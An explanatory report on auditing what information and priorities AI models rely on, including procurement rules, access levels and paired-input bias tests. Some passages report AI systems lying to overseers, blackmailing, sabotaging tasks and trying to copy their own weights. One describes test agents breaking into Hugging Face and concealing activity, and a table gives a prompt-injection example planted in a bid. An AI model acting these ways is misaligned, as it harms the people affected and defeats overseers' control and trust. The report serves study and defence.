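# Methods for assuring what information and reasoning an AI model relies on

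## What security controls establish and what they leave open

Assurance of an AI model's reasoning means finding out, with evidence that other people can check, which information the model uses to reach its answers and whose instructions or interests it favours. It mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and office assistants, and the products that companies build on them. Developers do this work on their own models, and buyers, regulators and independent auditors do it on models made by others. A model *relies* on a piece of information if changing that information alone changes its answers. A model's *priorities* are what it favours when two instructions, sources or interests conflict.

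Assuring what a model relies on is closely related to computer security, and organisations easily confuse the two. A ministry or purchasing department that wants to know whether it can trust an assistant tends to ask for familiar documents, such as proof of encryption, a list of authorised users, a security certificate or a contract. These documents are useful, but because of how a language model produces answers, they mostly don't show what information the model relies on or which information takes priority.

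### How a language model system produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a text and returns a probability for every *token* (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. In symbols, the model computes

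p(next token | x, θ)

where x is all the text so far and θ stands for the *weights*, usually billions of numbers that determine how the function behaves. The developer sets the weights by training. A training program adjusts them again and again, first so that the model better predicts a huge body of text, then so that its answers come closer to examples and ratings of good answers. Between x and the probabilities lie many layers of calculation. The list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text is an *activation*.

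The weights normally stay the same from one question to the next, but the input x changes, and the user writes only a small part of it. The provider usually puts its own instructions first, in a *system prompt* that the user may never see. The user's prompt follows. Many products add *retrieval*, in which a search program fetches documents from a store or the web and places them in the input. If the model can call tools, such as a calculator or a company register, their outputs are added too. Some products also insert notes from a memory of earlier sessions. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens, with markers that separate the provider's text from the user's and from the documents. Developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but this ranking is learned behavior and can fail.

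### The bid-ranking case

A hypothetical purchasing office buys pumps for a water utility and uses an assistant to rank supplier bids. A vendor built the assistant on another company's language model. An officer names the tender, the software retrieves the bids and the office's records on each supplier, a tool converts the prices into one currency, and the model scores each bid out of 100 and writes a paragraph of reasons. Under the tender rules, the criteria are price, technical quality and delivery time, and nationality carries no weight.

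The office has done what its security department asked. It encrypts its data, admits only authorised staff, and has a contract with a vendor that holds the usual certificates. Yet the assistant scores bids from one country's suppliers several points below equal bids from elsewhere. No single ranking looks odd, because bids are rarely equal and the assistant explains its scores by citing delivery risk or thin documentation.

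The penalty could have entered at any part of the system. The training text may have contained mostly bad news about that country's manufacturers, leaving the association in the weights. The vendor may have written an instruction to treat "high-risk regions" with caution. The document store may contain an old memo about one late shipment, which the search program fetches whenever the country's name appears. A tool may supply a commercial risk grade that already takes the country into account, or the memory may contain a colleague's remark. These causes would all produce much the same ranking, but each would need a different repair.

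### What each control proves

Encryption turns data into a form that only the holder of a key can read. The office encrypts its document store and its connection to the vendor, so a thief who copies the disk or taps the line cannot read the data as long as the keys stay secret. But an ordinary system has to decrypt the bids before the model can rank them. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, would not remove the penalty, because it has to return the same result as the same computation on the plain text.

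Access management controls who may do what. The system verifies an officer's identity, checks what her role permits, and logs what she does. The office can also give the assistant its own account, with permission to open only the bid folder. If the log is complete, it lists every document that reached the model. This is evidence about reliance, because a document that never reached the model cannot have affected the score, unless its contents were in the training data or someone repeated them elsewhere in the input. But the log does not show which of the listed documents affected the score. Withholding a field also does not remove the fact it records, because other fields can reveal it. If the office deletes the suppliers' nationality, their addresses, telephone prefixes and company names still indicate the country.

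The phrase "security certificate" covers two different things. A digital certificate ties a cryptographic key to a name, so that the office's computers can verify that they are connected to the vendor's server. It has no bearing on the quality of the answers. A security certification is an assessor's finding that an organisation or service met a list of security requirements, within a stated scope and at a stated time. Assessing a vendor's passwords, patches and backups does not involve checking how the model ranks bids. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is a US government scheme of this kind for cloud services. Hickok (2026) observes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that a FedRAMP authorisation would catch security vulnerabilities but would not help detect bias.

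Signing the weights is the control closest to the model itself. The developer computes a short fingerprint (a *hash*) of the weights file, which would change if any number in the file changed, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that a copy is identical, bit for bit, to the file the developer signed. If the weights already contained the penalty when they were signed, the office's copy will contain it too and still pass the check. The signature covers only the hashed file, so the weights will also pass if a vendor changes the system prompt, the document store or the search settings. An office that uses the model over the internet never has the file, so it depends on the vendor to verify the signature and report the result truthfully.

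Finally, a contract proves that the vendor made certain promises and that the office has remedies if the vendor breaks them. The vendor usually promises to keep the office's documents confidential, not to train on them, to report any breach and to delete everything when the contract ends. It can keep all of these promises while the assistant continues to subtract points. A promise of fair ranking would be more relevant, but the vendor may make it in good faith without knowing about the penalty, and the office can enforce it only after discovering the penalty by other means.

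The controls are still necessary. Suppose an auditor tests the assistant in March and finds the rankings fair. That finding applies only to the weights, system prompt and document store that were tested. Without signatures and access controls, the office cannot know that the same system is still running in April, or that nobody has since added a hostile note about a supplier to the store. Without reliable logs, the auditor cannot be sure which documents the model received during the test. The test cases also need to stay confidential, because a vendor who sees them in advance can tune the model to pass them. Any finding about what a model relies on requires knowing which system produced the answers, and auditors need conventional security to establish that.

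### Integrity and soundness

Security specialists divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these categories to advanced AI systems in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Confidentiality means keeping weights, training data, user inputs and outputs secret. Integrity means keeping the weights, training data and infrastructure free of tampering. Availability means that the service runs when people need it. Banerjee and Aarne think that market pressure takes care of availability and that confidentiality is getting more attention, but that government and industry give integrity too little.

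The bid-ranking assistant can satisfy confidentiality, availability and integrity if no outsider reads the bids, the service is up every morning, and nobody has altered anything since the vendor installed it. The term "integrity" is misleading here because it ordinarily means honesty. In security it means that a system is unchanged since its maker released it, so a model can have integrity and still be unfair.

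With conventional software, showing that a program is unaltered goes further towards showing that it is sound. Programmers write explicit instructions, so a reviewer can read the source code of a scoring program, establish that no line deducts points for nationality, and then use a signature to confirm that the office runs the reviewed version. Banerjee and Aarne point out that language models learn their behaviour from data instead of following programmed rules. Their billions of weights contain no line about nationality that a reviewer could look for. Without a comparable review, a signature on a model gives much less assurance that the model is sound.

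Their definition of integrity rules out secret modifications as well as unauthorised ones. An engineer with every permission who covertly trained a model to favour one client (a secret loyalty), or an outsider who planted text where the developer would collect it for training (data poisoning), would violate integrity even if the developer later signed the result. A penalty that the model picked up from ordinary news articles would not violate integrity, because nobody modified anything.

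Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of subversion because they think standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. This is plausible for a slant that evaluators know to look for, such as sympathy for a particular government in answers about politics. It is less reassuring for the purchasing office, because a standard evaluation does not include tenders for pumps, and a difference of a few points between bids shows up only if someone compares bids that are identical except for the country. Banerjee and Aarne's defence combines infrastructure security with audits of training data, examination of the finished model and live monitoring for harmful behaviour. They judge all four underdeveloped.

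### The model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat an AI model in a sensitive post as they treat an employee with a security clearance. The memorandum comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar conduct. Its argument has two premises, which correspond to the two elements of insider risk in US government policy. An insider has authorised access to information, networks or people, and uses that access in ways that do damage. The harm may be unwitting, so the definition does not require malice.

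The memorandum supports its first premise with a list of deployments. AI models now run on classified US military networks, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, has reached more than 1.3 million users. The second premise rests on experiments in which models leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere or lied to their overseers. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such behaviour in contrived adversarial settings may not carry over to deployment, and they can cite only occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. The models' access is therefore well documented, but the likelihood that they would deliberately misuse it remains uncertain.

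The purchasing office can use the argument without settling that uncertainty. Its assistant opens only permitted files and writes only in the score field. Access management checks each action against a list of permissions, so it does not detect the problem, which is the score itself. The log would show no violations either if a clerk prejudiced against foreign suppliers had entered the scores.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. That is too strong, because a prejudiced clerk affects only the files they handle, while a single model may score every tender in the organisation and those of other customers. Models are also easier to examine than people. An office can give a model the same bid a thousand times with one detail altered, but an employee would notice and object. The memorandum draws on this in recommending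 adversarial testing in the circumstances of the model's actual use, continuous monitoring, and controls for whatever the tests and monitoring miss. Pistillo and colleagues want organisations to keep validating a model's reliability, whereas current practice tends towards a single decision at the time of purchase.

### A contract regime for a model's priorities

Most procurement contracts go no further than rules for handling data. The US federal government has also tried to make a model's priorities a term of purchase. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, turned the order into instructions for buyers in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought,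 2025).

The memorandum rests on two principles from the order. "Truth-seeking" requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies must require compliance in every new contract for a language model, whatever its use. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there.

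What agencies must request as evidence is modest. The minimum consists of four items:

- the developer's acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a document that typically summarises training, known risks and benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency may ask for more information for a particular use, including the system prompts, the content filters, the training steps that affect factual accuracy, any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations, and whatever a reseller has added to the developer's model. It may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives the example of tests that use paired prompts on political topics. He advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that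 force vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. He warns that resellers will often have less information to provide than the original developer.

If the purchasing office were a federal agency, the four minimum items would not show how the assistant ranks pumps. The optional list would be more useful. Disclosing the system prompts would reveal a vendor's instruction about high-risk regions, and paired prompts are the right way to expose a penalty, provided that someone writes pairs of bids instead of pairs of political questions. A penalty from the training text would probably persist despite both measures. It is doubtful that such a penalty would breach the principles, because nobody encoded it intentionally and a preference about suppliers is hardly a partisan judgment. The office would have to base its argument on the word "objectivity".

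Hickok's main objection is that vendors evaluate themselves. She notes that OMB's April 2025 general memorandum on buying AI requires independent evaluation, while M-26-04 does not mention it, and that companies can tune their models to popular benchmarks. She also calls the treatment of existing contracts a loophole, because agencies need to amend them only "to the extent practicable". M-26-04 is somewhat stricter than that phrase suggests, since it also directs agencies to amend a contract before exercising any option to extend it. Her objection to self-evaluation still holds, because an agency that receives only what M-26-04 obliges it to request has the vendor's account of the model and no test of its own.

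The memorandum was still in force in autumn 2026 and expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB decides otherwise. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and issued templates for internal documentation, solicitations and contracts, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparently non-compliant output. Lyskawa (2026) reported a concern in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly.

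By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, loosened its requirements. Its June 2026 draft of a standard clause would have barred contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval references or system prompts, which are most of the places where the bid-ranking penalty could be hidden. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final version replaced these duties with a single duty to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told Will (2026), for *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually. That seems right, at least for the training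 data, because a contractor cannot honestly warrant the absence of a bias that neither it nor the developer knows how to rule out.

The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, nonetheless includes two provisions that the four minimum items of M-26-04 lack. The government may run its own automated assessments of a model for bias and truthfulness, and contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An agency with the skill to run such assessments could test the bid rankings itself. Contractors must also summarize the steps a system records when it retrieves documents or works through intermediate reasoning, but they need not explain the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Such a summary could show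 a purchasing officer that the assistant had opened the bid, the supplier's record and an old complaint, but not which of them lowered the score.

Both instruments govern what the government buys from vendors, not how an agency then uses those products when awarding contracts. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in late October that no federal acquisition rule yet covered the use of AI in evaluating bids.

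## Stating a testable claim and obtaining the access to test it

A testable claim names a factor, a change to that factor and the result that would count as a failure. A purchasing office cannot test the claim that an AI assistant "ranks bids fairly", because the claim does not specify which changes to a bid should change the score, or by how much. Once it has a testable claim, the office needs enough access to the system to make the change and observe the result, and vendors often limit that access.

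### Measuring reliance

A language model may give the same bid 80 points on one run and 76 on the next, so an auditor has to compare distributions of answers instead of single answers. She collects answers to the original input and answers to the same input with one factor changed. Such a deliberate change is an *intervention*. The model's reliance on factor f is the average distance between the two distributions:

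R(f) = average over x of D( p(answer | x), p(answer | x′) )

Here x is an input from the cases that the claim covers, x′ is the same input with only f changed, and D is a measure of distance. Suppose the assistant gives a bid 80 points in 70% of runs and 76 in the other 30%. After the auditor changes the supplier's country, it gives 80 points in 40% of runs and 76 in 60%. For scores, a convenient distance is the smallest average number of points that the first distribution must shift to match the second. Here 30% of the runs move by 4 points, so the distance is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points.

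Because this distance is never negative, opposite effects do not cancel. If the assistant scores a country's pumps 3 points lower and its valves 3 points higher, the average score does not change, but the average distance is 3. Chance differences do not cancel either, so two batches of runs on an identical bid will also show some distance. The auditor needs that distance as a baseline before she attributes any of the distance between bids to the country.

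Reliance also differs from a gap in scores between groups. One country's suppliers may score lower on average because they charge more. The intervention holds the price fixed, so any change in score beyond the baseline comes from the country.

### Evidence that falls short of reliance

A model may ignore information that is available to it, whether that information is in a document in its input or inside the model itself. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, discuss an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If a classifier trained on the model's internal states cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor has fairly strong evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to their politics, provided the classifier is good enough to find the information. If the classifier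 can distinguish them, the result is less informative, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

The reason a model gives for an output may also differ from what caused it. For example, an assistant might write that it lowered a supplier's score because of delivery risk. An auditor can test this by improving the delivery record in the model's input and checking whether the score recovers. If it recovers only when she changes the supplier's country, the stated reason was wrong.

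Finally, a test of one altered bid shows only what happened with that bid. A claim about a general tendency needs a sample from a defined range of cases, such as all pump and valve tenders above a certain value. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Random sampling supplies one such assumption. If 300 randomly drawn pairs of bids contain no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such pairs would fail, but she cannot conclude that none would. An average can also hide rare large errors. A 10-point penalty in one tender out of 50 averages only 0.2 points, so the claim should limit both the average change and the share of large changes.

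### Writing the claims for the bid-ranking case

The office can sort the factors by whether they must, may or must not affect the score. The limits below are examples, and the office would set its own before seeing any results.

| Status | Factor | Change to one bid | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must matter | Price | 10% lower | Score rises by at least 3 points on average |
| Must matter | Technical quality | Pump efficiency falls below the specification | Score falls by at least 5 points |
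| Must matter | Delivery time | Four weeks longer | Score falls by at least 2 points |
| May matter | Supplier's delivery record | One documented late delivery added | Score falls by at most 2 points, and the written reasons mention the delivery |
| May matter | Paperwork | Optional brochure removed | Score moves by at most 1 point |
| Must not matter | Supplier's country | Country, address, telephone prefix and company name replaced together | Less than 0.5 points beyond the variation between repeated runs |
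| Must not matter | Order of the bids | Order reversed | Same limit |
| Must not matter | Old memo about another supplier from that country | Memo added to the input | Same limit |

The factors that must matter are included because an assistant that gave every bid 70 points would treat all countries equally and be useless. The test in the country row changes every detail that would reveal the supplier's country and leaves price and delivery time unchanged. If sanctions law excludes some suppliers, the office should remove them before ranking the bids so that country can remain irrelevant to the ranking.

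Priorities need separate claims because they concern conflicts. A reasonable order of precedence is the law, the provider's rules, the office's instructions, the user's requests and, last, retrieved text. Each claim states which of two of these the model follows when they conflict.

| Conflict | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Law and provider's rules | The provider's prompt urges caution with "high-risk regions", and procurement law requires equal treatment | Country has no effect |
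| Provider's rules and office's instructions | The provider forbids disclosing other customers' data, and the office asks for it | The assistant declines |
| Office's instructions and user | An officer asks for five extra points for a favoured supplier | Scores follow the tender criteria |
| User and retrieved text | A bid contains a sentence ordering the assistant to award full marks | The assistant treats the sentence as part of the bid |

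The office should test all ten pairs of the five sources of authority, because a model may follow the order in one pair and not in another. Under this order, if no law requires equal treatment, the provider's warning about "high-risk regions" outranks the office's rule that nationality carries no weight. The office would then have to get the provider's prompt changed, which requires seeing it first.

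### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With *black-box access*, an auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. *Grey-box access* adds limited internal information, such as word probabilities or some activations. *White-box access* covers the whole model, including its weights. *Outside-the-box access* gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

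| Auditor receives | Claims she can test |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Whether a factor changes the answer, and which instruction wins a conflict |
| Word probabilities | The same claims with fewer runs, including shifts too small to change the usual answer |
| Activations | Whether the model represents a fact internally, and whether its internal state fits the reported answer |
| Weights | Whether changing an internal state changes the answer, and whether further training brings out suppressed behaviour |
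| Training data and records | Where a preference may have come from, and whether the developer introduced it deliberately |

An auditor who had every training document but could not query the model would be unable to test any claim in the claims table, so access to training data does not substitute for the other levels of access.

Even a test based only on answers requires control over the model's whole input. If the assistant's search program fetches different documents when the auditor changes the country, more than one part of that input has changed. Her result is still valid for the product as a whole, but to learn whether the search or the model caused the change in answers, she must be able to see the retrieved documents and hold them fixed.

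Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can easily query an AI system many times, the same methods work on any model, and black-box access carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. Cen and Alur also say the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this guarantee fails if the auditor tests a different configuration from the one customers use, or if the vendor alters the answers to queries it recognises as tests.

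### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Cen returned to the problem with two co-authors in November 2026. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how an auditor's success depends on access to the model, the number of queries and the computing power of the auditing tool. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the property of the model that the auditor wants to measure.
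2. Choose a score for how well the auditor measures it.
3. Design a *probe*, a neural network that estimates the property from whatever the auditor can see.
4. List the auditor's resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test the probe at every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw curves through the combinations that reach the same score.

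If one curve includes a combination with much access and few queries and another with little access and many queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. Goyal and colleagues applied the procedure to three tasks and ran each combination of resources 64 times.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
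| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Queries and probe size | Internal access | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between two groups in a classifier's average prediction. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the difference between groups is a property of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

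The manipulation task simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The substitute came from a similar input on which the model reached the opposite decision with similar confidence. Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the classifier's decisions, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw output score raised its average AUROC by 0.08. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer hardly at all, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.7, although it includes audits with a single query. When the substitute simply came from the nearest input with the opposite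 decision, the raw output score alone gave almost perfect detection.

These two tasks are weak evidence about language models because the probes could be far larger than the models they audited, and no auditor of a commercial language model will have that advantage. Each classifier has 865 parameters, based on the layer widths that Goyal and colleagues report, and the largest fairness probe was more than 200 times that size.

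The lie-detection task did use language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Its transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. The system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe had to tell lies from honest replies about simple facts. A small probe trained on 3,000 transcripts and given only the reply text scored between 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Adding access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 when it had that one layer and only 100 training transcripts, compared with 0.90 when it had 3,000 transcripts but only the text and word probabilities. It scored 0.98 with the layer and 3,000 transcripts. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

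These high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model picked a wrong multiple-choice answer for a user who had stated a harmful purpose, the score was close to guessing, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More training transcripts often made this transfer worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. The probe never received the system prompt, but the model did, and its activations could carry traces of that prompt. An auditor who reports 0.99 on one kind of lie has therefore given little evidence that the probe would detect the lies a deployed model might tell.

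The fairness result suggests asking for many queries before pressing for access to the model's internals, at least when the purchasing office is testing claims about how the assistant scores bids. Extra queries may not help if the office suspects that the vendor is altering answers during tests. The office could not run the seven steps on the vendor's model, because the procedure requires every level of access and known correct answers, so researchers have to run it on open models first. Their scores are lower limits, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

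### The dispute over internal access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors deeper access because black-box auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they easily miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Black-box auditors also cannot test a model separately from the filters around it, and a developer can tune the model's answers to known test questions. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of guessing. Goyal and colleagues also cite a blind auditing game in which a team with weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

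Firms object that access exposes trade secrets and private data. The concern has some basis, because researchers have extracted training data and inferred properties of a hidden model through ordinary query access. Sharing some internal quantities is riskier still. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor given certain products of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the weights.

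Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. An auditor could run analyses on the developer's servers through an interface that never releases the weights, perhaps after developing the analyses on a mock model. She could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international nuclear inspectors work on site. The law could also bind her to confidentiality and independence, as it binds financial auditors. These safeguards address the objection about leaks better than the one about cost, and Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem.

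Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments give it some support for simple fairness measures but count against it for manipulated answers, where outputs alone were useless. However, the extra evidence on manipulated answers came from activations, not source code.

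For now, access depends largely on what a developer will agree to. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some developers are bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the US House in July 2026. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), it would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations so that developers no longer assess themselves.

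### Terms of access in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

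The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. They could read the reasoning its agents had written, but could not change one element of the situation and rerun the model. Their account of why the agents joined the attack therefore rests mainly on the reasons the agents stated.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its own public presentation described agents using unauthorised message boards since May and compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation also did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced it, so the investigators could describe only one episode closely.

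The findings also depended on how much data the investigators received. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and brought the total to about 1,300. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent. They still had too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deception in the model's analysis.

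OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. It also says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to those conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but METR secured the right to publish the terms, so readers can at least see which questions nobody outside OpenAI was allowed to investigate.

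## Testing which inputs change the answer

Once the purchasing office has a written claim and permission to query the assistant, it can start with a *paired-input test*, an inexpensive experiment that compares the assistant's answers to two inputs that differ in only one factor. The test needs no access to weights or activations. Most of the work is keeping everything else the same and measuring how much the answers vary by chance.

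### Running a paired-input test

1. Choose one factor, the outcome to record and the smallest effect that would matter, and write them down before running anything.
2. Draw real inputs at random from the cases that the claim covers. Copy each one and edit the factor everywhere it appears in the copy.
3. Submit the two versions in separate sessions with the same settings, several times each.
4. Submit the unedited version again as a control, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
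5. Compare the answers within each pair, and correct the result for the number of factors tested.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office asks its assistant to accept or reject 400 bids for a shortlist, and then submits copies that differ only in the supplier's country. The recommendation stays the same in 360 pairs. In 30 pairs it turns from accept to reject, and in 10 it turns from reject to accept. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, ignores the 360 unchanged pairs. It asks how likely so uneven a split would be if each change were equally likely to go either way:

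χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the country made no difference, a value this large would occur in about two of every thousand tests (p is about 0.002). The net shift is (30 − 10)/400, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 points. The office should report the shift as well as the p-value, because even a tiny shift is statistically significant in a large enough test.

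Opposite effects cancel out in McNemar's statistic, unlike in the average distance used in the reliance formula. If 20 recommendations had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero, so the office should also compare the total number of changes with the control. If running the unedited bids twice produced only 12 changes, compared with these 40, the country would still appear to affect some decisions.

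An office that tests 20 countries at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and no country affects the answer. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The result above (0.0016 before rounding) would pass the first threshold of 0.0025, but with 40 countries that threshold would be 0.00125 and the result would fail.

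The 400 bids may also come from only 50 tenders, and bids for one tender share criteria and documents, so they are not 400 independent pieces of evidence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had the same problem with several sentences from one answer in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, a study of how models cite sources. They resampled whole questions at random, with replacement, 2,000 times, recalculated the result each time, and used the spread of those results as the confidence interval. The office can resample whole tenders in the same way.

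Khan and Bhuyan also report the smallest effect that their sample would probably have detected. An office needs that figure before it claims to have found no effect. If about 10% of pairs change, 400 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 4.4 percentage points. Detecting a shift of 1 percentage point would take about 7,800 pairs. Scores are more sensitive than accept-or-reject decisions, since a bid can lose three points without changing the decision.

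### Hiring decisions under realistic prompts

A paired test can be statistically sound and still miss an effect if its prompts are simpler than real ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With short, generic prompts, interview rates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in the four open-weight models they tested, which agreed with earlier studies.

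Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With material from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they removed it. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are weak evidence about current products, but the weakness in the simple tests doesn't depend on the model's age.

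The gaps also depended on combinations of prompt features. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the gaps disappeared, even with Meta's description in the prompt. They returned when Karvonen and Marks added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who varied one feature at a time from a simple starting prompt could have missed this. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations. The purchasing office can instead take complete prompts from its own logs and change only the country, so that the test includes the combinations that occur in practice.

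The strict instruction made Claude 4 Sonnet reject nearly everyone, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition. A model that rejects every candidate shows no gap between groups, even if it would favor one under less demanding criteria. The office should check that its test bids include plenty of borderline cases before treating a small gap as reassuring.

Karvonen and Marks also tested for *proxies*, details that still reveal a factor after someone has removed explicit mention of it. They took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college indicates more than race, so this result alone cannot prove that race was the cause. The gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised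 the models' internal signals of race, which they had located using a separate set of prompts, and this is better evidence that race was the cause.

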